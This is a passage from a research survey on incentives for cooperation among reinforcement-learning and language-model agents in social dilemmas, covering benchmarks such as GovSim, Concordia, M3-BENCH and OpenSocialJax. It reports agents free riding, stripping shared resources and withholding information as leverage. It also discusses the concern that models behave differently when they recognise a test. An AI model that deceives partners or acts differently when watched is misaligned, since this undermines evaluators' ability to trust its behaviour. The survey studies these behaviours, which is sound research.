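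A selfish agent needs an outside reason to care about its record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, exploiting a cooperator gains 1 point. If a later partner knows about it and defects in response, the cheat gets 1 point from that meeting instead of 3, so one well-informed partner is enough to make cheating a net loss for a patient agent. Letting agents choose their partners can also deter cheating. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which cooperation emerged among selfish learners once they could learn whom to play with. Few of the grid worlds covered here offer that choice, although agents in the Arena version of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix can decide whom to approach.

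### Norms learned from sanctions

A social norm is a shared pattern of approval and disapproval, like the one that drivers enforce with their horns. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn such patterns from each other:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, it either fires or holds back. Firing counts as disapproval and holding back as approval, and every agent learns of every such decision.
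2. Each agent uses these decisions to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at.
3. An agent gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't.

The tests used Allelopathic Harvest and a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, agents have to work and agree on which work to do. Groups with the classifier settled on one kind of work more often in both games and earned more, even after subtracting the harm from punishment. They fired at least as often as ordinary agents, so the gain came from their choice of whom to punish.

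Agents can learn a poor norm because they amplify whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. By the earlier estimates, an all-blue map would give every agent more than an even mixture does. But an all-red or all-green map would give half the agents about twice as much as an all-blue one, and the others no less. A study that reported only the rise in return would not show that the group had enforced an inferior rule.

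Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves still beat ordinary agents but did worse than agents with public records. When the experimenters let the classifier keep learning throughout training, returns rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier may have no examples left to learn from and may forget the rule.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language-model agent can learn the norms of an established group. The agent joins a community, for instance in a café, that follows an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. After 200 steps of observation and practice, the agent has to run two errands without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, did this in 55.3% of episodes on the familiar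 map. The human figure was 88%, but it counts only the best performance on each rule among the roughly four people who tried it.

Working out the rule was harder than following it. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the experimenters told it the rule. The models learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. NormGym is useful for testing learning, but it cannot show whether a norm would survive, because the environment marks every violation immediately and without error, and no agent has to give up anything to enforce the norm.

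### Institutions

An institution can settle which acts deserve punishment, so that members don't each have to guess. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) models this with a farming village where chieftains announce which of five fruits to pick. In some runs, the villagers obey one of several rival chieftains and criticise anyone who doesn't. In others, they ignore the only chieftain. A newcomer running on GPT-4 has to work out which chieftain, if any, the villagers obey.

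The "normative module" in the title helps the agent do so. Before acting, the agent predicts whether the village and each chieftain would criticise the action. It weights each chieftain by how well the chieftain's verdicts match the village's. With rival chieftains, agents with the module picked the approved fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while agents without it often failed to settle on that fruit. With one powerless chieftain, the agent with the module learned to ignore the announcements when there were five villagers to learn from, but not when there was only one villager. Each setting had only three runs.

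Sarkar and colleagues told the agents that the community does better when everyone picks the same fruit, but the simulation has no such payoff. The villagers also follow fixed scripts and lose nothing by criticising. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recognise an authority. It doesn't test whether obeying one brings any benefit, or whether the villagers would keep enforcing its rulings if that took time from their own harvest.

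Agents that make or change the rules are even rarer. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists rules and governance among four properties that a real society of agents would need. It notes that even in a simulation with 10,000 agents, the designer fixed the governance.

### Second-order free riding

A guard can stop farmers from stealing water, but each farmer would rather the others paid the guard. This is second-order free riding, which means benefiting from a system of punishments or rewards while leaving others to run it. Dong, Wang and colleagues analyse it in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), using a public goods game for ten agents. Contributing costs 1 and adds 3 to a pot that all the participants share equally. A punisher also contributes, and pays 0.35 per defector to take 2 from each.

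Suppose four agents contribute, four contribute and punish, and two defect. The pot holds 24, so everyone's share is 2.4.

| Type | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 2.4 − 1 | 1.4 |
| Punisher | 2.4 − 1 − 2 × 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Defector | 2.4 − 4 × 2 | −5.6 |

Punishment makes defection a very poor choice, but contributors who don't punish earn twice as much as those who do. Learning agents will therefore drift from punishing to only contributing. Once nobody punishes, an agent gains 0.7 by defecting, since a contribution of 1 returns only 0.3 to the agent that makes it. Dong and colleagues found that cooperation eventually collapsed from any starting mixture. It could survive if punishers also punished contributors who didn't punish, though it did so in only one of the three runs they illustrated.

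The same thing happened in Clean Up. Some agents learned to reward the cleaners, others ate the extra apples without rewarding anyone, and the group's return fluctuated. Dong and colleagues stabilised it by training agents that act alike to reward and punish alike. In a five-agent group, two agents then cleaned while the other three ate apples and rewarded them. But like guilt, this is a preference that the experimenters built in, and any agent without it can exploit those that have it.

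Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argue that social dilemmas have a "no free lunch" property. An institution that resolves one dilemma has to be run by somebody, which creates another dilemma, and an institution that resolves the second creates a third. They consider three ways out:

- Punishing may be much cheaper than cooperating. They reply that this fails when it is expensive to find out who broke the rules, as it is for many shared resources.
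- Members may punish together, so that nobody bears much of the cost. But coordinating them is costly too.
- A refusal to punish may damage an agent's reputation in other dealings. That gives agents a reason to fake a good reputation, and somebody then has to check the records.

The argument is a conjecture, and Leibo and colleagues list formalising it as an open question. Each new dilemma could be smaller than the last, until the remaining one is too small to matter. In Dong and colleagues' game, for example, punishers lose reward only when somebody defects, so in a group with no defectors they do as well as everyone else. But agents in such a group also lose nothing by giving up punishment, so the next defector may go unpunished. Monitoring is a harder problem because it reduces a group's reward even when nobody defects.

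Benchmark designers decide how severe this problem is when they set how much reward a punisher loses relative to the target. For each point the target loses, the punisher loses 0.02 in Hughes and colleagues' version of Commons Harvest, 0.10 in the reputation study's Clean Up and 0.175 in the ten-agent game above. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to reduce the total reward that punishers lose. Its agents vary how often they punish, and punish more severely when the defection is worse. Results like this need to be tested at several ratios, since a method that works at 0.02 may fail at 0.2.

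### What free, perfect enforcement hides

The contract example in the section on incentives fined a defector 1.5, which was enough because defecting gained only 1. Suppose instead that the enforcer catches a defector with probability $p$ and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability $q$. The contract now deters defection only if

$$(p-q)\times1.5>1.$$

If the enforcer catches 80% of defectors and wrongly fines 20% of cooperators, the left side is 0.9 and the contract fails. Raising the fine to 2 would work, but wrongly fined cooperators would pay more.

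Enforcement also needs funding. Suppose an inspector is perfectly accurate but charges a fee, and the two players choose separately whether to offer to pay it. If both offer, they split the fee. If neither does, there is no inspector and both defect. When only one player pays, the table lists that player first.

| Inspector's fee | Both pay | One pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | no fee to pay |
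| 1.5 | 2.25, 2.25 | 1.5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.75, 1.75 | 0.5, 3 | 1, 1 |

At a fee of 1.5, the payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, so each player would pay if the other didn't, but would rather the other paid. At 2.5, they are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player has a selfish reason to pay, even though the inspector would still raise the pair's total from 2 to 3.5.

With free enforcement, this contract would reach a total of 6 on the benchmark. The total falls to 3.5 if the players must pay a fee of 2.5, and to 2 if the fee is voluntary. A rival method that needed no inspector and reached a total of 4 would score below the contract with free enforcement but above it with either kind of fee. The players could write the fee into the contract, but somebody would still have to collect it. If the environment collects it, the designers have solved the second dilemma for the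 agents, and the study should report this.

### What a reset removes

At the end of an episode, most environments restore the starting map and erase agents' reputations, debts and savings, so agents can't build up wealth from one episode to the next. Every agent returns, however badly it did, and no new agents join. Normally, only what the agents have learned carries over.

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) claims that "episodic resets destroy the pressure that produces social structure". Its wider argument is that cooperation is a problem only for parties who can gain or lose, and that a language model trained to predict text has never had anything at stake. The paper proposes training agents in mixed-motive worlds where consequences persist.

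The pilot experiment had 540 agents from three model families, playing in groups of four. Each agent requested materials from a shared store over eight periods. In one condition, the prompt described the payoffs but nothing carried over between periods. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50, used 20 per period to operate and dropped out for good if the reserve reached zero. An agent had to request an average of at least 13.75 per period to last all eight periods.

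The reserves did change behaviour. Agents without them often took more in the last period. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 17.7 units more than its earlier average, and Llama 4 Maverick took 9.2 more. With reserves, these increases shrank to 6.0 and 0.6 units. Afterwards, the experimenters asked the agents how much they would take for each level of the others' requests. When the others took little, Llama agents with reserves said they would take 12.1 units less than those without, and Amazon's Nova Pro agents 8.8 less. Reserves did not change Claude's answers. No agent in any condition planned to take the maximum whatever the others did, whereas about 30% of people free-ride in a related public goods experiment.

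This only weakly supports the claim about resets. As Downes and colleagues admit, their world contains no dilemma. The store granted every request in full, and no agent's request affected anyone else's survival, so no agent could free-ride. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves went bankrupt when they could have taken more without harming anyone, which suggests they were following the story in the prompt rather than the payoffs. The reserves also came with extra arithmetic and a running balance, either of which might explain the change. Every group played a single run of eight periods, so the pilot didn't compare a world that resets with one that doesn't.

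Reinforcement-learning agents have developed turn-taking, punishment and shared norms even when episodes reset. The agents still have something at stake, because their rewards change how they behave in later episodes. However, a pressure that takes effect only after an episode ends cannot influence them if the reset erases it.

Removing the resets won't help if agents ignore the distant future. The reputation study used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward 1,000 steps away count for about 0.004% of an immediate one. The discount factor would have to be about 0.9993 for that reward to count half as much as an immediate one.

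*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes a common-pool grid world that runs for a million steps without resets while its population grows and shrinks. A run like this yields only one history, and an early collapse can make the rest of it useless. A test that takes less compute would restore the map after each episode but carry over names, debts and savings for, say, ten episodes. Agents in the control group would see the same records and balances, but these would not affect what they could do next.

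### Competitive pressure

A fishing company that limits its catch may lose customers to one that doesn't, and eventually close. Restraint can therefore disappear from an industry even if no company changes its policy. AI agents face similar selection when users switch from one product to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the intensity of selection, meaning how fast this process runs, as crucial for predicting which behaviour will spread.

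The three-player public goods game from the first section shows how quickly competitive pressure can reduce cooperation. Suppose half of a large population cooperates, agents meet in random groups of three, and each type's share of the next generation is proportional to its total payoff. At first, cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 1.5, so the cooperators' share falls to 40%, then 30%, then 21%. Over the same three generations, the average payoff falls from 1.25 to 1.10. Agents that cooperate because of a built-in sense of guilt would decline in the same way, however well they behaved in training.

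Several simulations include selection. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agent $i$ compares its score with that of a random peer $j$ and copies the peer's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If the peer scored 0.2 higher, the probability is 55% when $\beta=1$ and 88% when $\beta=10$. Agents play four games before each comparison. That number matters, because with few games a cooperator can be lucky enough to land among other cooperators and outscore defectors elsewhere. With many games the luck averages out, which favours whatever does best against arbitrary partners.

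Competition does not always favour greedy agents, especially when they need their victims to survive. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) started a population with equal shares of three types of language-model agent, and the type that simply maximised its payoff took over in the Coin Game. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), small programs have to evolve a way to copy themselves and can steal energy from each other, but each theft wastes some energy. Stealing stayed limited in this simulation, and programs that stole heavily could end up in evolutionary dead ends.

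The replacement rule can itself create a conflict. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, an agent that defects on a cooperator scores less than it would by cooperating, but more than its partner. If the lower scorer of each pair drops out, defecting against a cooperator guarantees survival, while cooperating only ties. Removing agents whose scores fall below a fixed level, as bankruptcy does, avoids this conflict.

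Softer forms of selection may also change behaviour. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks made up 9–14% of language-model agents' actions under moderate pressure to survive, but that there were none when every agent survived and they competed to reproduce. *The Energy Society* (2026) ties an agent's survival to the cost of running its model and lets agents donate energy to each other, in both competitive and cooperative versions. A study of incentives could use either kind of pressure, but it should also run the same game without any, to separate the effect of selection from that of learning.

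### Shocks and cooperative resilience

A group that shares water well in a normal year may stop cooperating in a drought. Cooperative resilience is a group's ability to maintain its members' well-being during such a disruption and recover afterwards. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested it on the pair of agents that share one apple tree, with three shocks in each 5,000-step episode. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random for 150 steps starting at step 3,750.

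Agents trained on a mixture of the learned reward and their own individual reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes. They also harvested more and kept the tree alive longer than selfish agents, random agents and agents trained with QMIX, a method built for teams. They had higher resilience scores than the selfish and random agents, but their scores were not significantly higher than those of the QMIX agents.

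The researchers then tried a larger world with four agents, three trees and a single shock, over 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

| Training | Resilience score | Apples eaten | Average length in steps | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Own reward only | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| None (random actions) | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

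The first two resilience scores do not differ significantly, even though selfish agents destroyed the resource four times as often. The score combines several indicators, so it is an imprecise measure of collapse. Studies should report the collapse rate directly, along with the time a group takes to return to its earlier harvest.

When one episode contains several shocks, a group that strips the tree after the first never faces the second, so only the more careful groups face the later shocks. Running each shock in a separate episode, and comparing it with an undisturbed run from the same starting point, would show which kinds of disruption a group can withstand. A shock can also change the incentives themselves, as scarcity does in Gathering, so researchers need to redraw the Schelling diagram under drought conditions before concluding that the agents failed to adapt.

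## Running the tests with language-model agents

A neural network that learns Clean Up from scratch begins by moving at random. A language-model agent instead starts with a description of the game and what its model has already learned about fairness, overfishing and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It can also bargain with the other agents in words.

Language-model agents make incentive methods easier to compare because the same agent can sign contracts in one run and build a reputation in the next without retraining. But their selfishness is harder to guarantee. A reinforcement learner is selfish because it learns only from its own reward, whereas developers usually train language models to be helpful. A language-model agent is selfish only as far as its instructions make it so, and a small change in their wording can change the result.

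Another difficulty is that an agent may repeat what it has read about a classic game without working out the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests for this with four versions of each game. The first is the classic game, the second changes the story and the names of the actions, and the third also changes the numbers. In the fourth, the behaviour familiar from human experiments is no longer advantageous. In the repeated dilemma, for example, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, so an agent that still defects is probably repeating what it has read.

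### GovSim and the later fisheries

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test of whether language models can share a resource, and many later studies build on it. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons every month, or 10 tons each, without reducing the next month's stock. GovSim also includes a shared pasture and a polluted river, which use the same arithmetic.

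Each model played five runs of up to 12 months in each of the three settings. With perfect management, each agent would collect 120 units.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average collected per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

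The Llama agents used up the resource in the first month and got 20 units each. Much of the failure came from poor understanding. In a separate test, each model chose a catch on its own, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. In 2024, GovSim therefore measured the ability to think ahead at least as much as the willingness to cooperate.

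Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Adding the sentence lengthened survival by four months on average. But it also gave agents the sustainable amount, so they no longer had to calculate it, and this may have helped more than the moral idea.

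Conversation helped too. Among the four models that survived most often, overuse rose by about 22% when the agents could not talk, and more than half of what they said was negotiation. But the arrangements they reached were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. GovSim's measure of overuse is worth checking against the code before reuse, because the printed formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. Under that formula, five agents could empty the lake by taking 20 tons each and still show no overuse.

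In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight newer models in a harsher fishery, where an agent drops out if it can't cover its needs of 7 units a round. The community lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% of runs it did so without anyone starving. When agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, the share of runs in which the community lasted and no one starved rose to 75.0%, but that gain was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

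Laws did little good when the lake could feed only four of the five agents. Only 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation. Letting the models reason at length raised this to 27.5%, as did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. Every group that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed at least one member, whereas ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. Rehm's main measure counts both outcomes as success because it excludes only starvation, so a study that reported only this measure would not distinguish expelling a member from feeding one.

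The agents in GovSim all have the same role and right to fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) changes this by giving one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. It also summarises an earlier public-goods study, SanctSim, in which reasoning models were more likely to avoid paying for punishment and to free-ride.

### Agents told to maximise their own points

GovSim's instructions are designed to favour neither greed nor cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues instead told six models to maximise their own points, which gives a clearer selfish baseline. In one-shot dilemmas, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then added ways to make cooperation more rewarding. Scores again run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (the cooperative outcome).

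| Mechanism | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including the record of the partner's past partners | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

A mediator is a third party that players can let decide for them. It announces its plan in advance, such as cooperating if every player has delegated and defecting otherwise. The last column shows the results of simulating users who switch to whichever models earn the most. This selection made outcomes worse without a mechanism, but with one it removed the models that played badly and left groups that cooperated almost fully. The result for repeated play is the most impressive, because repeated play needs no enforcer.

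Average scores do not show which models gained from the contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557.

The models handled reputation poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, although agents then had less reason to protect a good reputation. The amount of history an agent sees can greatly affect how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, playing the Prisoner's Dilemma without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time at every history length. Studies should therefore vary the length of the history, as they would the number of players.

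### The 2024 Concordia contest

The successor to the Melting Pot contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which a game master decides what happens when agents act. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results for 25 teams. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and teams could change only the code around it, such as its memory, calculations and prompts. This kept richer teams from winning by using a better model. The five worlds were:

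| World | What the agents decide | Skills the organisers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, after talking | Persuasion, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Which pub to visit with friends who have different tastes | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Prices in a fruit market | Negotiation, calculation |
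| Labor Collective Action | Whether to strike or keep earning wages | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State Formation | The terms of an alliance between two villages | Negotiation, persuasion |

As in Melting Pot, agents met unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as visitors. The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. An agent may be unable to reach 1 with the partners it meets, so this doesn't mean that agents achieved 43% of what they could have. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline.

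Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In a measurement layout, the kind of model used on the earlier contest, skill at persuasion also best separated the top agents from the baseline. However, the skill labels overlap heavily with the worlds, since persuasion is listed for every world except Haggling and following conventions only for Reality Show. The estimates therefore partly reflect how hard each world was for a small model.

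Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, of which there were only 14. This suggests that they had tuned the agents to the scenarios they could see. The organisers also found agents losing track of their goals or getting distracted, which they often attributed to the underlying model. The contest shows what careful design could achieve with Gemma 2 9B in 2024, but not how much of the difficulty remains for a stronger model.

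### Scoring actions, reasons and messages

An agent that cooperates for nine rounds may be planning to cheat in the tenth. *M3-BENCH* tries to detect such plans by scoring agents' reasons and messages as well as their actions. Eleven models and 50 people played its games, with and without conversation. The games range from one-shot two-player games to games of hidden roles and bluffing. These are the average scores at the hardest level, out of 100.

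| Player | Actions | Stated reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| Humans | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The models built for long reasoning explained their choices best but communicated worst. *M3-BENCH* also concludes that people were more consistent across the three scores than the models, especially at this level. That conclusion is based on a separate consistency statistic. The averages do not show it, because the gap between the highest and lowest score is 7.2 points for humans but 2.5 for GPT-5.1 and 2.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

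Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, also judged the stated reasons. The main findings held when the researchers used other judges. A deeper limitation is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action. The reasons are still useful when they contradict the action, since an agent that promises to cooperate and then defects deserves attention whatever caused the mismatch.

### Hidden rules in OpenSocialJax

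OpenSocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, hides the rules of its games so that a model can't just reproduce a memorized solution. Its versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest are called OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest.

In OpenCleanup, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order. The four basic tools give 16 ordered pairs, seven of which have an effect. Five each clear light waste of one colour, one turns dark waste into medium waste, and one turns medium waste into light waste. The game can assign these seven effects to the pairs in $16!/9!$ ways, or about 58 million. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. For each colour, the game shuffles which stage gives the highest reward and which lets the tree regrow fastest. This gives $6^{10}$ rule sets, or about 60 million.

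The tens of millions of rule sets all pose the same problem of who will clean or who will hold back, and each model played under only three of them per game.

Each of the eight models played in a team of five copies of itself. An episode had five trials of up to 400 steps, all with the same map and rules, so agents could use what they had learned from one trial to the next. They kept notes between trials but could not talk to each other. One episode can take 10,000 model calls, which explains why there were only three seeds.

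In OpenCleanup, most teams did much better after the first trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 ate their first apple at step 157 on average in the first trial and at step 47 in later ones. But fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on, as measured by the effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. If two agents do 40% each and a third does 20%, the effective number is 2.8. The effective number fell over the trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning how to make the tools.

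A falling number can also mean a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues checked the total amount of cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B cleaned about as much as before and maintained their returns. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free riding. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent that never entered the river ate 39 apples, while a teammate cleared 49 squares and ate none. The first agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

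In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended, and most did so early, when regrowth still mattered. The instructions explained the basic problem, so the teams were not confused about it.

| Model | Share of hidden payoffs known by the end | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
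| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 0.62 | 8.9 |

Claude and DeepSeek agents learned the same share of the payoffs, but the Claude agents earned about 50% more. Although Claude's teams kept the orchard alive for longer, each Claude agent ate only about 16 apples, compared with 14 for each DeepSeek agent (calculated by dividing the return by the points per apple). Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from eating apples at the right stage.

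That restraint also faded. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that saving apples was pointless because others would take them. The instructions did not mention that the other agents were copies of the same model.

### One cooperative agent in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team. In OpenHarvest, the Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as the weaker teams had.

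Self-interest can explain both results more simply than generosity in the first and giving up in the second. Every agent received instructions that only its own score counted. In the Schelling diagrams described earlier, a lone cooperator in OpenCleanup scores higher than an agent in a group where nobody cooperates, while in OpenHarvest defecting always gives a higher score. An agent that pursued its own score skilfully could therefore clean in the first game and grab apples in the second.

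The published results can't show whether cleaning was a sacrifice for Claude's agent, because they compare its return in the mixed team with its return in a better team. Testing this would require a run in which Claude's agent stops cleaning and the other four agents stay the same. If its return fell, cleaning was in its own interest, and if its return rose, cleaning was a sacrifice.

Cleanup also needs fewer cooperators than Harvest. One agent that keeps cleaning can keep some apples growing for everyone, but an agent that harvests sparingly can't stop four others from stripping a patch.

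### The case against relying on these games

Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that cooperation in such games is poor evidence of how agents will behave in the real world. Tilli raises four objections, and recent work has weakened some more than others.

A Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to interpret but leaves out most of what matters in a real dispute. Adding detail makes it harder to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. This was a problem in GovSim even though its rules are simple. *M3-BENCH* argues that simple games help isolate the cause of a failure. That is a good reason to use them for diagnosis, but it doesn't address what they leave out.

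Tilli also objects that framing can change a model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. The evidence cited is from 2023, when Lorè and Heydari found GPT-3.5 highly sensitive to the story around a game, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Newer models do better in some respects. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that a partner's emotions had no overall effect on reasoning models, and saw early signs that these models are better at telling similar-looking dilemmas apart. But the problem persists in Rehm's fishery, where one added sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

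Models may also rely on what they have read about the classic games. Hidden rules help, since no model can have memorised which tools clean the river, but they don't disguise the dilemma. OpenCleanup's instructions even give the game's original name. Reversing the payoffs is a stronger check.

The objection that language-model agents lack strategic ability has lost the most force with newer models. An agent that can't pursue a goal may cooperate only by accident, which would give false reassurance. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that leading models now play close to the theoretical optimum in several competitive games. How readily they cooperate depends more on which company made them than on their size or reasoning ability. Tewolde and colleagues found near-universal defection, which also shows that models can identify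 when defecting is to their advantage.

A model that can respond to incentives may not do so. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a game about shared climate risk, including a version with no risk, where contributing could not raise a player's own payoff. Most models still contributed about a fair share. In a run with risk, such models would appear to be cooperating because of it. A study of incentives therefore needs a condition in which cooperating can't raise an agent's own payoff.

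Poor scores can also mislead. In the image-based version of Coins in *VS-Bench*, OpenAI's o3 scored −0.4 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best play scores 100. It was good at collecting coins but also took its partner's. A score near zero in Coins can therefore come from skilled selfishness or from picking up coins at random. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) distinguishes selfishness from lack of skill by examining agents' reasoning in tasks where they lose nothing by helping. The o3 agents often described information as leverage, while GPT-4.1-mini agents seldom withheld anything on purpose and did badly because they lacked skill.

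The last objection, that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, is the hardest to answer. Tilli cites several studies of this from 2024 and 2025 and considers the risk greatest when a simulation looks unlike agents' usual work. An agent in OpenSocialJax reads that it is in a grid world, on trial 3 of 5, so it has little reason to think anything real is at stake. Hidden rules don't change that, and stronger models may be better at noticing that nothing is at stake. One partial check is to present the same payoffs as an ordinary work task, such as sharing a computing budget, and see whether the agents behave differently.

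### Testing properties separately

Tilli's alternative is to study the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, in two kinds of research. One finds out how a property affects what happens when agents interact. The other measures how far a given agent has that property. The proposed list has 27 properties in five groups:

- motives, such as altruism, spite and how much an agent values future rewards
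- understanding of itself and others, such as judging whom to trust
- communication and commitment, such as keeping promises, making threats and deceiving
- norms, such as following them and sanctioning those who don't
- strategy, such as pursuing goals consistently and resisting exploitation

Researchers can test one property with many small, varied tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording or general reasoning ability. Agents may also find some of these tasks harder to recognise as tests. Whether a property is good or bad depends on the agent's other properties and the setting, so the list doesn't classify them that way. For example, an agent that keeps its promises but can't detect liars is easy to exploit.

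The first kind of research is harder. Tilli's example is universalization in GovSim, where the added sentence changed the agents' information as well as their moral reasoning. Tilli also acknowledges that an agent's properties depend on the other agents in its group. Claude's agents showed some restraint among copies of themselves and almost none in the mixed team, so testing them in only one of these groups would have led to a wrong prediction about the other.

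Tilli would therefore keep simulations as a way to test predictions. To do this in OpenCleanup, researchers could first measure how each model responds to scripted partners who clean a lot, a little or not at all. They would then write down which models they expect to end up cleaning in a mixed team before running the game. If the prediction failed, either the measurements were poor or they left out a property that mattered.

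## Judging whether results carry over to real cases

Researchers can check a prediction about OpenCleanup by running the game again, but a prediction about a real fishery may take years to check. By then, a government may have changed the fishing rules based on the prediction. How much evidence a result needs therefore depends on what its authors claim.

### Three claims that need different evidence

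Suppose agents in a simulated fishing village overfish until the experimenters introduce a fine. Someone could use that result to support any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
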